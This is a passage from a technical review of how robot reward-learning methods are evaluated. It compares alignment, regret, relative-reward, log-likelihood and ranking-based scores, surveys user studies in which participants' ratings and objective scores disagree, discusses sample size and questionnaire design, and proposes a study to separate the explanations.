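The two estimates have the same alignment score. On the way to the first goal, B loses the user more than six times as much reward as A does. When the goal moves, only B drives perfectly. A researcher who tested only one goal would have found a clear winner, but which estimate won would have depended on the goal they chose.

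This happens because behaviour does not change smoothly with the weights. A vehicle passing an obstacle may take the same detour over a wide range of weights, then switch to the other side once the weight on path length passes some threshold. An error in the weights does not affect the user if it stays within that range, but near the threshold even a tiny error can make the outcome much worse for them.

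### The worst case for each class

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that if the alignment score is even slightly below 1, there is no limit to how large the regret can be. Estimate B can illustrate why:

1. B's weights point in a different direction from the user's, so there are trade-offs that the user would accept and the robot would refuse. One is to make the path 1 unit longer and 1.2 units smoother. The user gains 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, but under B's weights the change is worth 0.48 − 0.6 = −0.12.
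2. Suppose the only two available paths differ by exactly this trade-off. The robot takes the shorter one, and the user loses 0.1.
3. Now multiply the trade-off by 100. The user loses 10. Multiply it by 10,000 and the user loses 1,000, while the alignment score is still 0.98.

A closer estimate leaves fewer such trade-offs, but some remain unless the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. With estimated weights of (0.501, 0.499), the alignment score is 0.999998, but the robot still refuses a path that is 1 unit longer and 1.002 units smoother.

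The third step needs features that can grow without limit, and a real table has edges. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that they did not work out when a tighter bound would hold, but a simple one follows from the definition of regret. Write $\phi^*$ for the features of the person's best motion and $\hat{\phi}$ for those of the robot's choice:

$$\text{regret} = w^* \cdot (\phi^* - \hat{\phi}) = (w^* - \hat{w}) \cdot (\phi^* - \hat{\phi}) + \hat{w} \cdot (\phi^* - \hat{\phi}) \le \lVert w^* - \hat{w} \rVert \, \lVert \phi^* - \hat{\phi} \rVert$$

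The term $\hat{w} \cdot (\phi^* - \hat{\phi})$ cannot be positive, because the robot chose the motion that scores highest under $\hat{w}$. Regret is therefore at most the weight error times the distance between the two motions' features. For weight vectors of length 1, an alignment score of 0.98 means a weight error of 0.2, so if no two motions' features are more than 1 apart, regret cannot exceed 0.2. This limit is somewhat reassuring, but in a scene where the best motion has a reward of only 0.2, the robot could still lose all of that reward.

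Reward-based scores have a different worst case. A robot can earn a high relative reward in the training scene and a relative reward as close to 0 as you like in a new one. Take a robot that carries dishes through a kitchen, with each route scored from 0 to 1 for speed and for safety, and a user who cares equally about both:

1. The training kitchen has one route that is both the fastest and the safest. The robot takes it whatever it has learned about the balance between the two. Even a robot with weights of (1, 0), which cares only about speed, gets a relative reward of 1.
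2. A second kitchen has two routes. One is slow but safe, with features (0, 1), and the user values it at 0.5. The other is barely faster and dangerous, with features (0.02, 0), and the user values it at 0.01.
3. The robot takes the dangerous route, because 0.02 is more than 0. Its relative reward is 0.01/0.5, or 2%, and a smaller advantage in speed would bring it even closer to 0.

The robot never had to choose between speed and safety in the training kitchen, so its perfect score there was no evidence of how it would choose.

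### How often the scores part

Worst cases can be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran simulations. The three tasks involved a vehicle with three features, a driving simulator with four, and a robot arm serving drinks with eight. For each task, they drew 100 random weight vectors, picked some to represent users, and treated all 100 as estimates that a robot might have learned. They then correlated the scores across estimates within each of about 1,000 combinations of user and scene.

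| Correlation between | Vehicle | Driving | Serving drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score and relative reward, average | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.30, 0.96 | −0.39, 0.96 | −0.06, 0.87 |
| Relative reward in training and in new scenes, average | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.50, 0.97 | −0.57, 0.90 | −0.21, 1.00 |

The ranges matter more here than the averages. For some users and scenes, alignment predicted reward almost perfectly. For others, estimates with an alignment score of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the relative reward (after rescaling). In easy scenes, nearly any estimate with an alignment score above 0.5 was close to optimal. A reader cannot tell from the alignment score alone which of these cases applies.

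None of these estimates came from learning. A robot that has answers to learn from should end up closer to the truth than a random draw, and the correlations among good estimates could be higher or lower than these. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also say that they did not study how common the problem is in published work. At least a mild form of it occurs in the 2024 simulations by Dennler and colleagues. With eight features, the search method CMA-ES had a slightly better alignment score than its modified version, CMA-ES-IG, but clearly worse regret.

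The meaning of an alignment score also depends on which weights the researchers allowed. When all weights are between 0 and 1, as they were in the random draws, two independent random vectors of eight weights have an average alignment of about 0.76. The average is 0 if weights are as likely to be negative as positive. A score of 0.76 could therefore mean that a robot has learned a good deal if negative weights were allowed, but nothing if they weren't.

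The obvious remedy for reward-based scores is to test in several scenes, as is routine elsewhere in machine learning. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest also searching for the scenes in which the robot does worst, since random test scenes may miss them.

### A teaching study with two answers

In Mirenzi and Admoni's table-setting study, two objective scores led to different conclusions about real teachers. Each of the 101 participants shared a robot with a simulated co-teacher. They took turns teaching it two rounds at a time for 16 rounds, starting with the co-teacher. A screen hid the co-teacher's lessons, so participants' idea of what the robot knew kept going out of date. The same would happen in a family where one person teaches the robot where the mug goes without knowing that someone else already has.

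With one robot, participants had to guess what it had learned in the meantime. Two others began each of the participant's rounds with a statement, which showed two table arrangements with the better one marked. One chose a statement that summarised its average belief. The other also tracked what the participant had seen, and chose the statement that would correct as much as possible of the participant's outdated idea of what the robot had learned.

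Mirenzi and Admoni measure the size of a correction in bits, where ruling out half of the remaining possibilities counts as 1 bit. In their two-dimensional illustration, a teacher has missed a lesson worth 2 bits. The tailored statement supplies all 2 bits, while the summary supplies only 0.68. The summary rules out weights far from the robot's average belief, but the teacher may have already ruled out most of those.

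| | Final alignment score | Regret removed in participants' own rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored statements against none | 0.30 (p = .006) | 0.24 (p = .038) |
| Tailored statements against summaries | 0.24 (p = .018) | 0.07 (p = .476) |

Each effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences. If those differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 means that about 59% of participants ended up with a better-aligned robot when it used tailored statements instead of summaries. An effect of 0.07 means that about 53% removed more regret, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

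Tailored statements beat summaries on one score and not on the other, and there are several ways for both results to be true. One comes from the features. The reward for placing an object depends on its position relative to the plate, $x$ and $z$, through three weights:

$$r = a x + b z - c\,(x^2 + z^2)$$

With a positive $c$, this is highest at $x = a/2c$ and $z = b/2c$. If the robot's learned values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the cup are all half the correct size, it will still put the cup in exactly the right place, but it will underestimate how much the cup matters compared with the fork and knife. If the three objects have weights of equal overall size, that mistake lowers the alignment score from 1 to 0.96 and leaves regret at 0. Alignment can therefore improve without changing where the robot puts anything.

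The scores also cover different rounds. Final alignment reflects everything the robot learned from both teachers, while the regret score measures only what changed during the participant's eight rounds. Suppose regret starts at 1. With summaries, the co-teacher removes 0.5 and the participant removes 0.3, which leaves 0.2. With tailored statements, the co-teacher removes 0.6 and the participant again removes 0.3, which leaves 0.1. Final alignment is better with tailored statements, but the participant's regret score is the same. This could happen if participants used the tailored statements to teach things that made the co-teacher's next lessons more effective. The regret score is also limited because participants can't remove regret that the co-teacher has already removed.

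Mirenzi and Admoni changed the score and the rounds at the same time, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Calculating final regret and the alignment gained in participants' own rounds would distinguish between them without any new data.

The difference between the two results may also be due to chance. A significant result next to a nonsignificant one does not show that the two effects differ. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.04 to 0.44 for alignment and from −0.13 to 0.27 for regret, so both results are compatible with the same modest benefit.

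Participants' ratings of the robot's progress and of how clear and useful the statements were might have helped, but the results section does not report them. They would be unusually informative here because the instructions and interface were identical for the two kinds of statement, so participants who preferred one robot could not have been responding to its label.

### Predicting answers

Mirenzi and Admoni could compute both scores because they had assigned the goal. When people teach their own goals, the alignment score and relative reward can't be computed, because both require the person's true weights. Wilde and colleagues therefore used log-likelihood, which requires only some extra answers from the person for the software to predict.

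Their user studies show that such a score can improve without a clear change in people's ratings. Participants taught a drink-serving robot either by choosing between two motions, with "about equal" as a third option, or by moving a slider to show how strongly they preferred one. Eighteen people compared the two methods with random queries, and another 14 compared them with queries chosen for information gain. Log-likelihood was clearly better with the slider in both groups (p < .001). But participants' ratings of the motion the robot had learned did not differ significantly between the methods. Ratings were slightly higher for choices in one group and for the slider in the other.

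Simulations in the same paper suggest a reason. In a driving task, after 20 queries chosen for information gain, the alignment score was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 without it, but relative reward was 1 with the slider and 0.97 without it. The simulated car drove almost perfectly either way. If the same was true of the drink-serving robot, participants would have had little difference to notice. Wilde and colleagues draw this parallel and suggest that harder tasks might reveal a difference.

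Another possibility is that the software learned people's slider habits as well as their goals. The model also estimates how readily each person pushes the slider to the end, and it was tested on predicting slider answers. A robot that had learned these habits would predict the answers better even if its estimate of how the person wants their drink were no more accurate. An appendix repeats the comparison with a mixture of slider answers and choices, which would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

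### Rankings in place of a reference reward

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score that is easier to interpret. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient starts from a person's ranking of some behaviours and checks how far a reward function would rank them in the same order. It takes every pair that the person compared and computes

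$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function treats as ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person treats as ties. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It gives 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, a coefficient of 0.6 means the person and the reward function agree on 80% of pairs.

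In the paper's example, a reward function gives a car 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 points on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The remaining pair counts no more than any other, even though most people would consider whether to risk a crash the most important question on the list.

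The coefficient stays the same when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, so it avoids the units problem that makes regret hard to compare across tasks. However, it depends on which behaviours the person ranks. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, because similar behaviours may not expose a fault. In their test domain, 12 behaviours were usually enough. Across 54 reward functions, coefficients based on 12 behaviours had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with coefficients based on 1,200, and the average rose to 0.93 with 25 behaviours.

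Even two scores that need no reference reward can disagree. Suppose a robot predicts ten of a person's choices and gives the right answer a probability of 51% each time. It ranks every pair correctly, so its coefficient is 1. Another robot gives the right answer 99% on nine choices and 1% on the tenth, for a coefficient of 0.8. The log-likelihoods are −6.7 for the first robot and −4.7 for the second. The second robot has the better log-likelihood because its confidence is mostly justified, which the coefficient doesn't take into account.

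### Engineers as the participants

The participants in both studies of the coefficient were reinforcement-learning practitioners, who design reward functions for software agents. Their task was to satisfy a person the researchers called the domain expert, not to teach a robot their own preferences.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water on a small grid and spend as little time hungry as possible. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each function's coefficient, and to 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. With the coefficient, average workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 7.

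Most of the comparisons were lopsided, however. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the worse reward function went without hunger for only one or two steps out of 200 on average, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The study also had no actual expert. The researchers produced the expert's ranking from the number of steps without hunger, so the coefficient relied on a reference reward in this study even though it does not need one.

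The 2026 study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, came closer to real use. One of the researchers chose the better landing attempt in each of 148 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven other practitioners then adjusted eight reward weights to match those choices. All 11 saw how their current weights scored the clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final weights landed on the pad in 63% of test flights, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is significant in a one-sided test (p = .042), but a two-sided test would give about .08. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported less workload, although they changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

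The individual results are more revealing than the averages. These two participants ended up with nearly the same weights:

| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to pad | −1 | −1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **Trajectory Alignment Coefficient** | 0.68 | 0.62 |
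| **Landings on the pad** | 0% | 100% |

The alignment score between these two sets of weights is 0.998, yet agents trained with one set always reached the pad and agents trained with the other never did. The coefficient is slightly higher for the set that failed. The engine penalty is one likely cause. Its weight is only −0.1, compared with 10 for landing safely, but it applies at every step in which the engine runs, so 200 steps subtract 20 points, twice the reward for landing safely.

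This is only one pair of participants. Across all 11, the coefficient and the landing rate had a rank correlation of about 0.65, so a higher coefficient usually meant better landings. But the coefficient is calculated on existing clips, while training searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which may not resemble any of those clips.

*Two Acts* also reports a way to learn the weights automatically, by training them to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient on the same 148 comparisons. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the agents of participants who saw the coefficient. Agents trained with the simulator's default reward function landed 100% of the time. A high coefficient on rankings that were used for training is not independent evidence, so researchers need new comparisons to check the result.

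Someone teaching a robot at home could supply such comparisons by ranking a dozen videos, without reference weights or knowledge of reward functions. Researchers did not try this in either study, and they did not ask the person whose preferences the reward function was meant to capture whether they liked what the trained agent did.

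## What the cases share and where they differ

User studies of reward learning differ in whose goal the robot had to learn, what participants saw before they gave an opinion, and what the questionnaire asked. In the table below, "better" means the proposed method did better than its main alternatives, and "no clear difference" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Study | People | Goal | Seen before rating | What the rating covered | Objective score | Ratings | Score |
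|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losey and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | Assigned | Robot's motion during teaching | Whether it understood | Error in the motion | Better | Better |
| Jonnavittula and Losey | 10 | Assigned | Learned behaviour | Whether it learned, trust | Weight error, regret | Better | Better |
| Mehta and Losey | 15 | Assigned | Learned behaviour | Whether it learned | Regret | Better | Mostly better |
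| Tung and colleagues | 25 | Assigned | Queries | Ease, workload | Reward correlation | Better | Better |
| Merker and colleagues, demonstrations | 12 | Assigned | Old behaviour, in one condition | Workload, favourite method | Normalized reward | No clear difference | Better |
| Merker and colleagues, informed prior | 12 | Assigned | Queries | Ease, purpose, workload | Normalized reward | No clear difference | Better |
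| Merker and colleagues, explanation | 12 | Assigned | Queries | Ease, purpose, workload | Normalized reward | Better | Better |
| Wilde and colleagues | 18 and 14 | Own | Learned behaviour | Fit to preferences | Log-likelihood | No clear difference | Better |
| Habibian and colleagues, first study | 10 | Own | Queries, then learned behaviour | Fit to preferences | None for learning | No clear difference | Unknown |
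| Habibian and colleagues, deployment | 10 | Own | Queries | Decision to deploy | Regret | Better | Similar |
| Dennler and colleagues | 14 | Own | Queries, best behaviour on request | Adaptation, ease, ranking | Alignment and regret, simulated users only | Better | Similar or slightly worse |
| Bhat and Shi, no starting estimate | 24 | Own | Advice and its outcome | Trust, reliance, felt success | Performance under stated priorities | Better | No clear difference |
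| Basu and colleagues | 15 | Own | Rides | Comfort, safety, everyday use | None (exact replay) | Many preferred another car | Perfect by design |

In all seven rows with an assigned goal, the proposed method recovered the reference reward better, and in five of them participants also rated it higher. None of the six rows with participants' own goals has both results. One reason for the difference is that researchers cannot compute a reward-recovery score for a goal they cannot observe. Another is that ratings and scores agree more easily when the goal is assigned, because participants judge the robot by the same instructions that define the score.

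The table has too few rows, and they are too closely related, for a count of agreements and disagreements to settle much. Three of the five agreements come from studies that share a co-author and had weak baselines, and two rows come from the same 12 people. Four explanations of the disagreements are still worth checking against the table, because each fits some rows but not others.

### Ratings of the teaching

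Participants may be rating how pleasant the robot was to teach. The query study by Merker and colleagues tests this best, because participants could read the explanation but could not see the informed prior. The explanation alone improved normalized reward by 1.55 standard deviations of the individual differences, and the prior alone improved it by 1.36. The explanation also reduced workload by 0.89 standard deviations, but the prior changed it by only 0.05.

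One rating, ease, does not fit this pattern. The explanation's effect on it depended on which prior the robot used (p = .025), so the prior did influence participants' experience, probably through the pairs of motions it led the robot to show.

People can also judge the teaching separately from its result. Mehta and Losey's participants found the methods about equally easy but rated some as having learned much better than others. Bıyık and colleagues' participants preferred the motions learned by one method, though they did not know which queries it had produced. This explanation therefore works best where the questionnaire asked about the teaching. It cannot explain the preferences of Basu and colleagues' passengers, who had not knowingly taught the cars anything.

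### Behaviour that participants never saw

Ratings and scores cannot disagree only because participants haven't seen what the robot learned, since Wilde and colleagues showed them and the ratings still did not follow the score. In Tung and colleagues' study, the ratings and the score agreed without participants seeing what the robot learned, but those ratings concerned only the queries.

The deployment study by Habibian and colleagues fits this explanation best. Nobody in that study deployed the information-gain robot, although an earlier group had rated its learned motion fairly highly.

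The robot behaviour people see also affects how efficiently they teach. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019), 36 workers at a horticultural site taught a robot arm to pick plants from a tray of 100. After each demonstration, one group watched the robot pick the plant they had just shown it, while another watched it try the four corner plants and the one in the centre. A further group chose its own tests. The researchers measured teaching efficiency as the share of plants the robot could pick divided by the number of demonstrations. The group that saw the five fixed tests taught significantly more efficiently than both the group that saw replays and the group that chose its own tests (p < .001 for both).

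The replay group had also seen learned behaviour, but only in the one place where the robot was most likely to succeed. Most participants in the table who saw learned behaviour had a similarly limited view, because they watched the robot do the task they had just taught.

### A reference reward that differs from the participant's goal

The driving study is the clearest example of this problem, since many students did not want to be driven the way they drove. An assigned goal reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reference reward weights four features equally, but a participant cares twice as much about keeping the mug upright as about each of the others. A robot that learns this person's weights perfectly gets an alignment score of

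$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 2}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{7}} = 0.94$$

A robot that learns equal weights scores a perfect 1, although it has learned this person's goal less well. If the participant tried both robots in a scene where the difference mattered, they would rate the other robot higher despite its lower score.

An error in the reference could explain a disagreement only if one method happened to match the reference better and the participant's preferences worse. An error that affects all methods equally lowers all their scores without changing their order. Nothing in the two studies by Merker and colleagues suggests that participants disliked the behaviour that scored best, but the researchers did not ask them about it, so the table cannot rule out this explanation for those studies.

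### What 12 participants can show

Suppose 12 people try two methods and each names a favourite. The usual check is a sign test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if everyone chose by tossing a coin. A 9 to 3 split has a two-sided p value of .15 and a 10 to 2 split has a p value of .04, so at least 10 people must prefer the same method for the result to be significant at the .05 level.

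If 70% of all users truly prefer the new method, the chance that at least 10 of the 12 will choose it is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{12-k} = 0.168 + 0.071 + 0.014 = 0.25$$

| Users who truly prefer the new method | Chance of a significant result with 12 people |
|---|---|
| 70% | 25% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 90% | 89% |

A study would need about 50 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that 70% of users prefer a method. If many teams each ran a 12-person study of a method that learned better and that 70% of users preferred, about three quarters of the teams would report no significant preference, even if the improvement in reward was large enough to be significant in every study.

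Small studies also exaggerate the effects that do reach significance. With 12 participants, at least 83% must prefer the new method for that preference to be significant, even if the true figure is 70%. This may have inflated some of the strong agreement in the table's smallest studies.

Twelve people can be enough to detect a difference in reward but too few to detect one in ratings, because the number needed depends on how large the difference is relative to how much it varies from person to person. When 12 people try both methods, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The informed prior's effect on reward was much larger than that. A difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the ratings would be worth knowing about, but detecting it reliably takes about 50 people.

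The prior's apparent lack of effect on workload is therefore uncertain. The published averages and effect sizes imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 points either way on the 100-point scale. The explanation reduced workload by about 7 points, so any effect of the prior was probably smaller than that.

Sample size cannot explain the cases in which participants noticed a difference. Dennler and colleagues found clear preferences with 14 people, and Bhat and Shi found much higher trust in the robot that adopted people's priorities with 24. Bhat and Shi may have needed more participants for the performance score, however.

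### How researchers build and test questionnaires

A study can also miss a difference because its questionnaire measures opinions badly. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) examined 110 papers with Likert-type questionnaires from the 2016 to 2019 meetings of a leading conference on human–robot interaction. Only three papers had scales that were both properly designed and properly tested.

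| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Calling a single item a Likert scale | 29% |
| At least one design problem, such as too few items or no reliability figure | 37% |
| Fewer than four items for a complex attitude | 18% |
| Standard tests on single items without checking for skewed answers | 21% |
| Not checking or reporting the assumptions behind a test | 56% |
| No correction when testing one hypothesis several times | 11% |

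Calling a single item a scale is misleading but doesn't change the data, and statisticians disagree about how harmful it is to use standard tests on single items. The missing corrections are more worrying. When Schrum and colleagues applied a strict correction to the papers that had left one out, on average 40% of a paper's reported results were no longer significant. They stress that this does not prove any paper's conclusions wrong, and they admit making similar mistakes in their earlier work.

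They recommend at least four items for an attitude as complex as trust. Of the studies in the table, only Dennler and colleagues' is known to have used four per scale. Habibian and colleagues used two, as did Merker and colleagues in their query study, and Wilde and colleagues used one. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a scale with $k$ items, where $r$ is the reliability of one item:

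$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If one item has a reliability of 0.5, a scale of two such items has a reliability of 0.67 and a scale of four has 0.8. Unreliable ratings make real relationships look weaker. Suppose people's true opinions of their robots correlate at 0.6 with a perfectly measured reward score. The measured correlation would be about 0.42 with a single item and about 0.54 with a four-item scale. To detect the correlation reliably, a researcher would need about 42 participants with the single item but only about 25 with the four-item scale.

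The wording of questionnaire items also affects ratings. In their review, Schrum and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of people agreed with a statement and 60% also agreed with a negative version of it. Reversed items can offset this tendency to agree, but they confuse some people, so Schrum and colleagues make no firm recommendation about them.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a scale that others have tested. The HRI Scale Database's *Need a scale for your research but aren't sure how to find the best one?* describes a panel of experts who rate commonly used scales on 13 questions about how the scales were developed and validated. Even a well-validated trust scale measures only trust, so a study of reward learning also needs items about whether the robot does what the person wants.

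### Confidence in a robot that has not learned

The most dangerous disagreement would occur if a person confidently deployed a robot that had learned the wrong goal. None of the studies in the table reports such a case. Even if none of the nine people with stable preferences in the deployment study by Habibian and colleagues deployed a robot too early, the true rate of early deployment could be as high as 28%, and the task included only robots that were able to learn.

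*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest case with measurements. In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. One version of the character had no information about shape, so it could not learn the outer-ring rule.

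Participants rated how well the character understood each rule. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the character's actual performance:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \text{rated understanding} - \text{actual performance}$$

A positive discrepancy means the person overestimates the learner. For example, if someone rates the learner's understanding at 6 out of 7, which becomes 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it finds the right bin only a third of the time, the discrepancy is 0.5.

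Participants first taught without feedback, then taught a character that moved to the bin it predicted before each object was placed. For the character that could not learn about shape, this feedback significantly reduced the discrepancy on the outer-ring rule (p < .0001). Huang and colleagues report that people kept teaching it the rule until they realised that this was impossible, which suggests that they had been overestimating the character. The paper shows the sizes of the discrepancies only in a chart. Because the feedback always came second, practice may also have contributed to the reduction.

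The reward score moved the other way. With feedback, people gave this character more examples, many of them for the rule it could not learn, and its final performance was significantly worse, even though their opinion of it had become more accurate.

Feedback can also make teachers overconfident about what a learner understands. Another character could learn both rules but began with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. In one version it always moved to its best guess at the same speed, however unsure it was, and teachers tended to overestimate how well it understood the outer-ring rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that the constant speed made the character look equally confident in every guess.

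In a follow-up with a physical robot, the only feedback was where the robot looked. Nine of 17 students realised that it was looking at the bin it predicted they would use. The others thought it was watching where an object came from, or took its glance down at the bin in front of it as a nod that it had understood, when it was only guessing.

People also show their confidence in the robot by when they stop teaching it. In the other experiment in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, 30 novices taught a robot to get through a maze from anywhere in a start zone, giving as many demonstrations as they thought necessary. If a teacher stopped while the robot still failed from some starting points, the researchers classified them as overestimating the robot. Median teaching efficiency was 7.6% without feedback and 13.4% when people could see a map of the robot's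 successes and failures.

However, these figures do not show how many people stopped too early. An efficiency of 7.6% could mean that the robot succeeded from 91% of starting points after 12 demonstrations, or from 46% after six. Only the second teacher would have been badly overconfident, and the main results include no confidence ratings that could identify such people. The evidence therefore shows that people can overestimate a robot they are teaching, but not how often they would deploy one that had learned the wrong goal.

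### A study that could separate the explanations

The following design would need about 100 participants. Each would teach two tasks, one with an assigned goal and one with a goal of their own. They would teach each task to two robots, in varying order. Both robots would ask for help in the same way, but one would have a hidden improvement, such as the informed prior. Participants could then prefer the improved robot because of the pairs it showed or what it learned, but not because of different instructions.

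Participants would rate the learned behaviour twice on the same four-item scale, right after teaching and again after watching each robot in five new scenes. The first rating would have to be a prediction of the robot's performance. The researchers would choose the scenes in advance, because people in the plant-picking experiment taught less efficiently when they chose their own tests. Some scenes should force a trade-off between features, for example by leaving no route that is both far from the laptop and low over the table. Separate items would cover ease and workload.

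For each task, each participant would also make 30 choices that neither robot learns from. Ten would be too few to measure how well a robot had learned one person's preferences, because if its true accuracy were 80%, the standard error would be about 13 percentage points on ten choices, compared with 7 on 30. Participants would make half of the 30 choices before watching the new scenes and half afterwards, in case watching changes what they want.

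When the goal is assigned, researchers could measure both regret and how well the robot predicts these choices, then check how closely the two measures agree. If robots that predict the choices well also have low regret, prediction accuracy would be a more credible measure for people's own goals.

The four explanations would lead to different results:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
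|---|---|
| Ratings track the teaching | After watching, people still rate a robot higher if it was easier to teach, even when the two robots learned equally well |
| People never saw the learned behaviour | Ratings follow the scores only after people watch the new scenes |
| The reference reward was not the person's goal | After watching, ratings follow the held-back choices better than they follow regret |
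| The study was too small | Ratings favour the better robot, by an amount that 12 people would usually miss |

More than one of these could be true. To test the first three, the researchers would correlate the difference between each person's two ratings with the difference between the robots' scores. With 100 people, they would have about an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. They would detect a 70% preference for one robot about 98% of the time, but a 60% preference less than half the time. Testing 100 people with a physical robot arm would be expensive, so a team might run the full study in simulation, as Mirenzi and Admoni did with 101 people, and repeat part of it with the arm.

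Finally, participants would decide whether each robot should work alone, once before watching the new scenes and once after. To make the decision matter to them, part of their payment could depend on how the robot then performs in scenes they have not seen. In an extra task, half of the participants would teach a robot that cannot learn one feature, and the researchers would tell them this only afterwards. If 10 of those 50 people let the robot work alone, the estimated rate of unfounded confidence would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 34%. Comparing the decisions before and after watching would show how many of those mistakes a few minutes of well-chosen tests can prevent.
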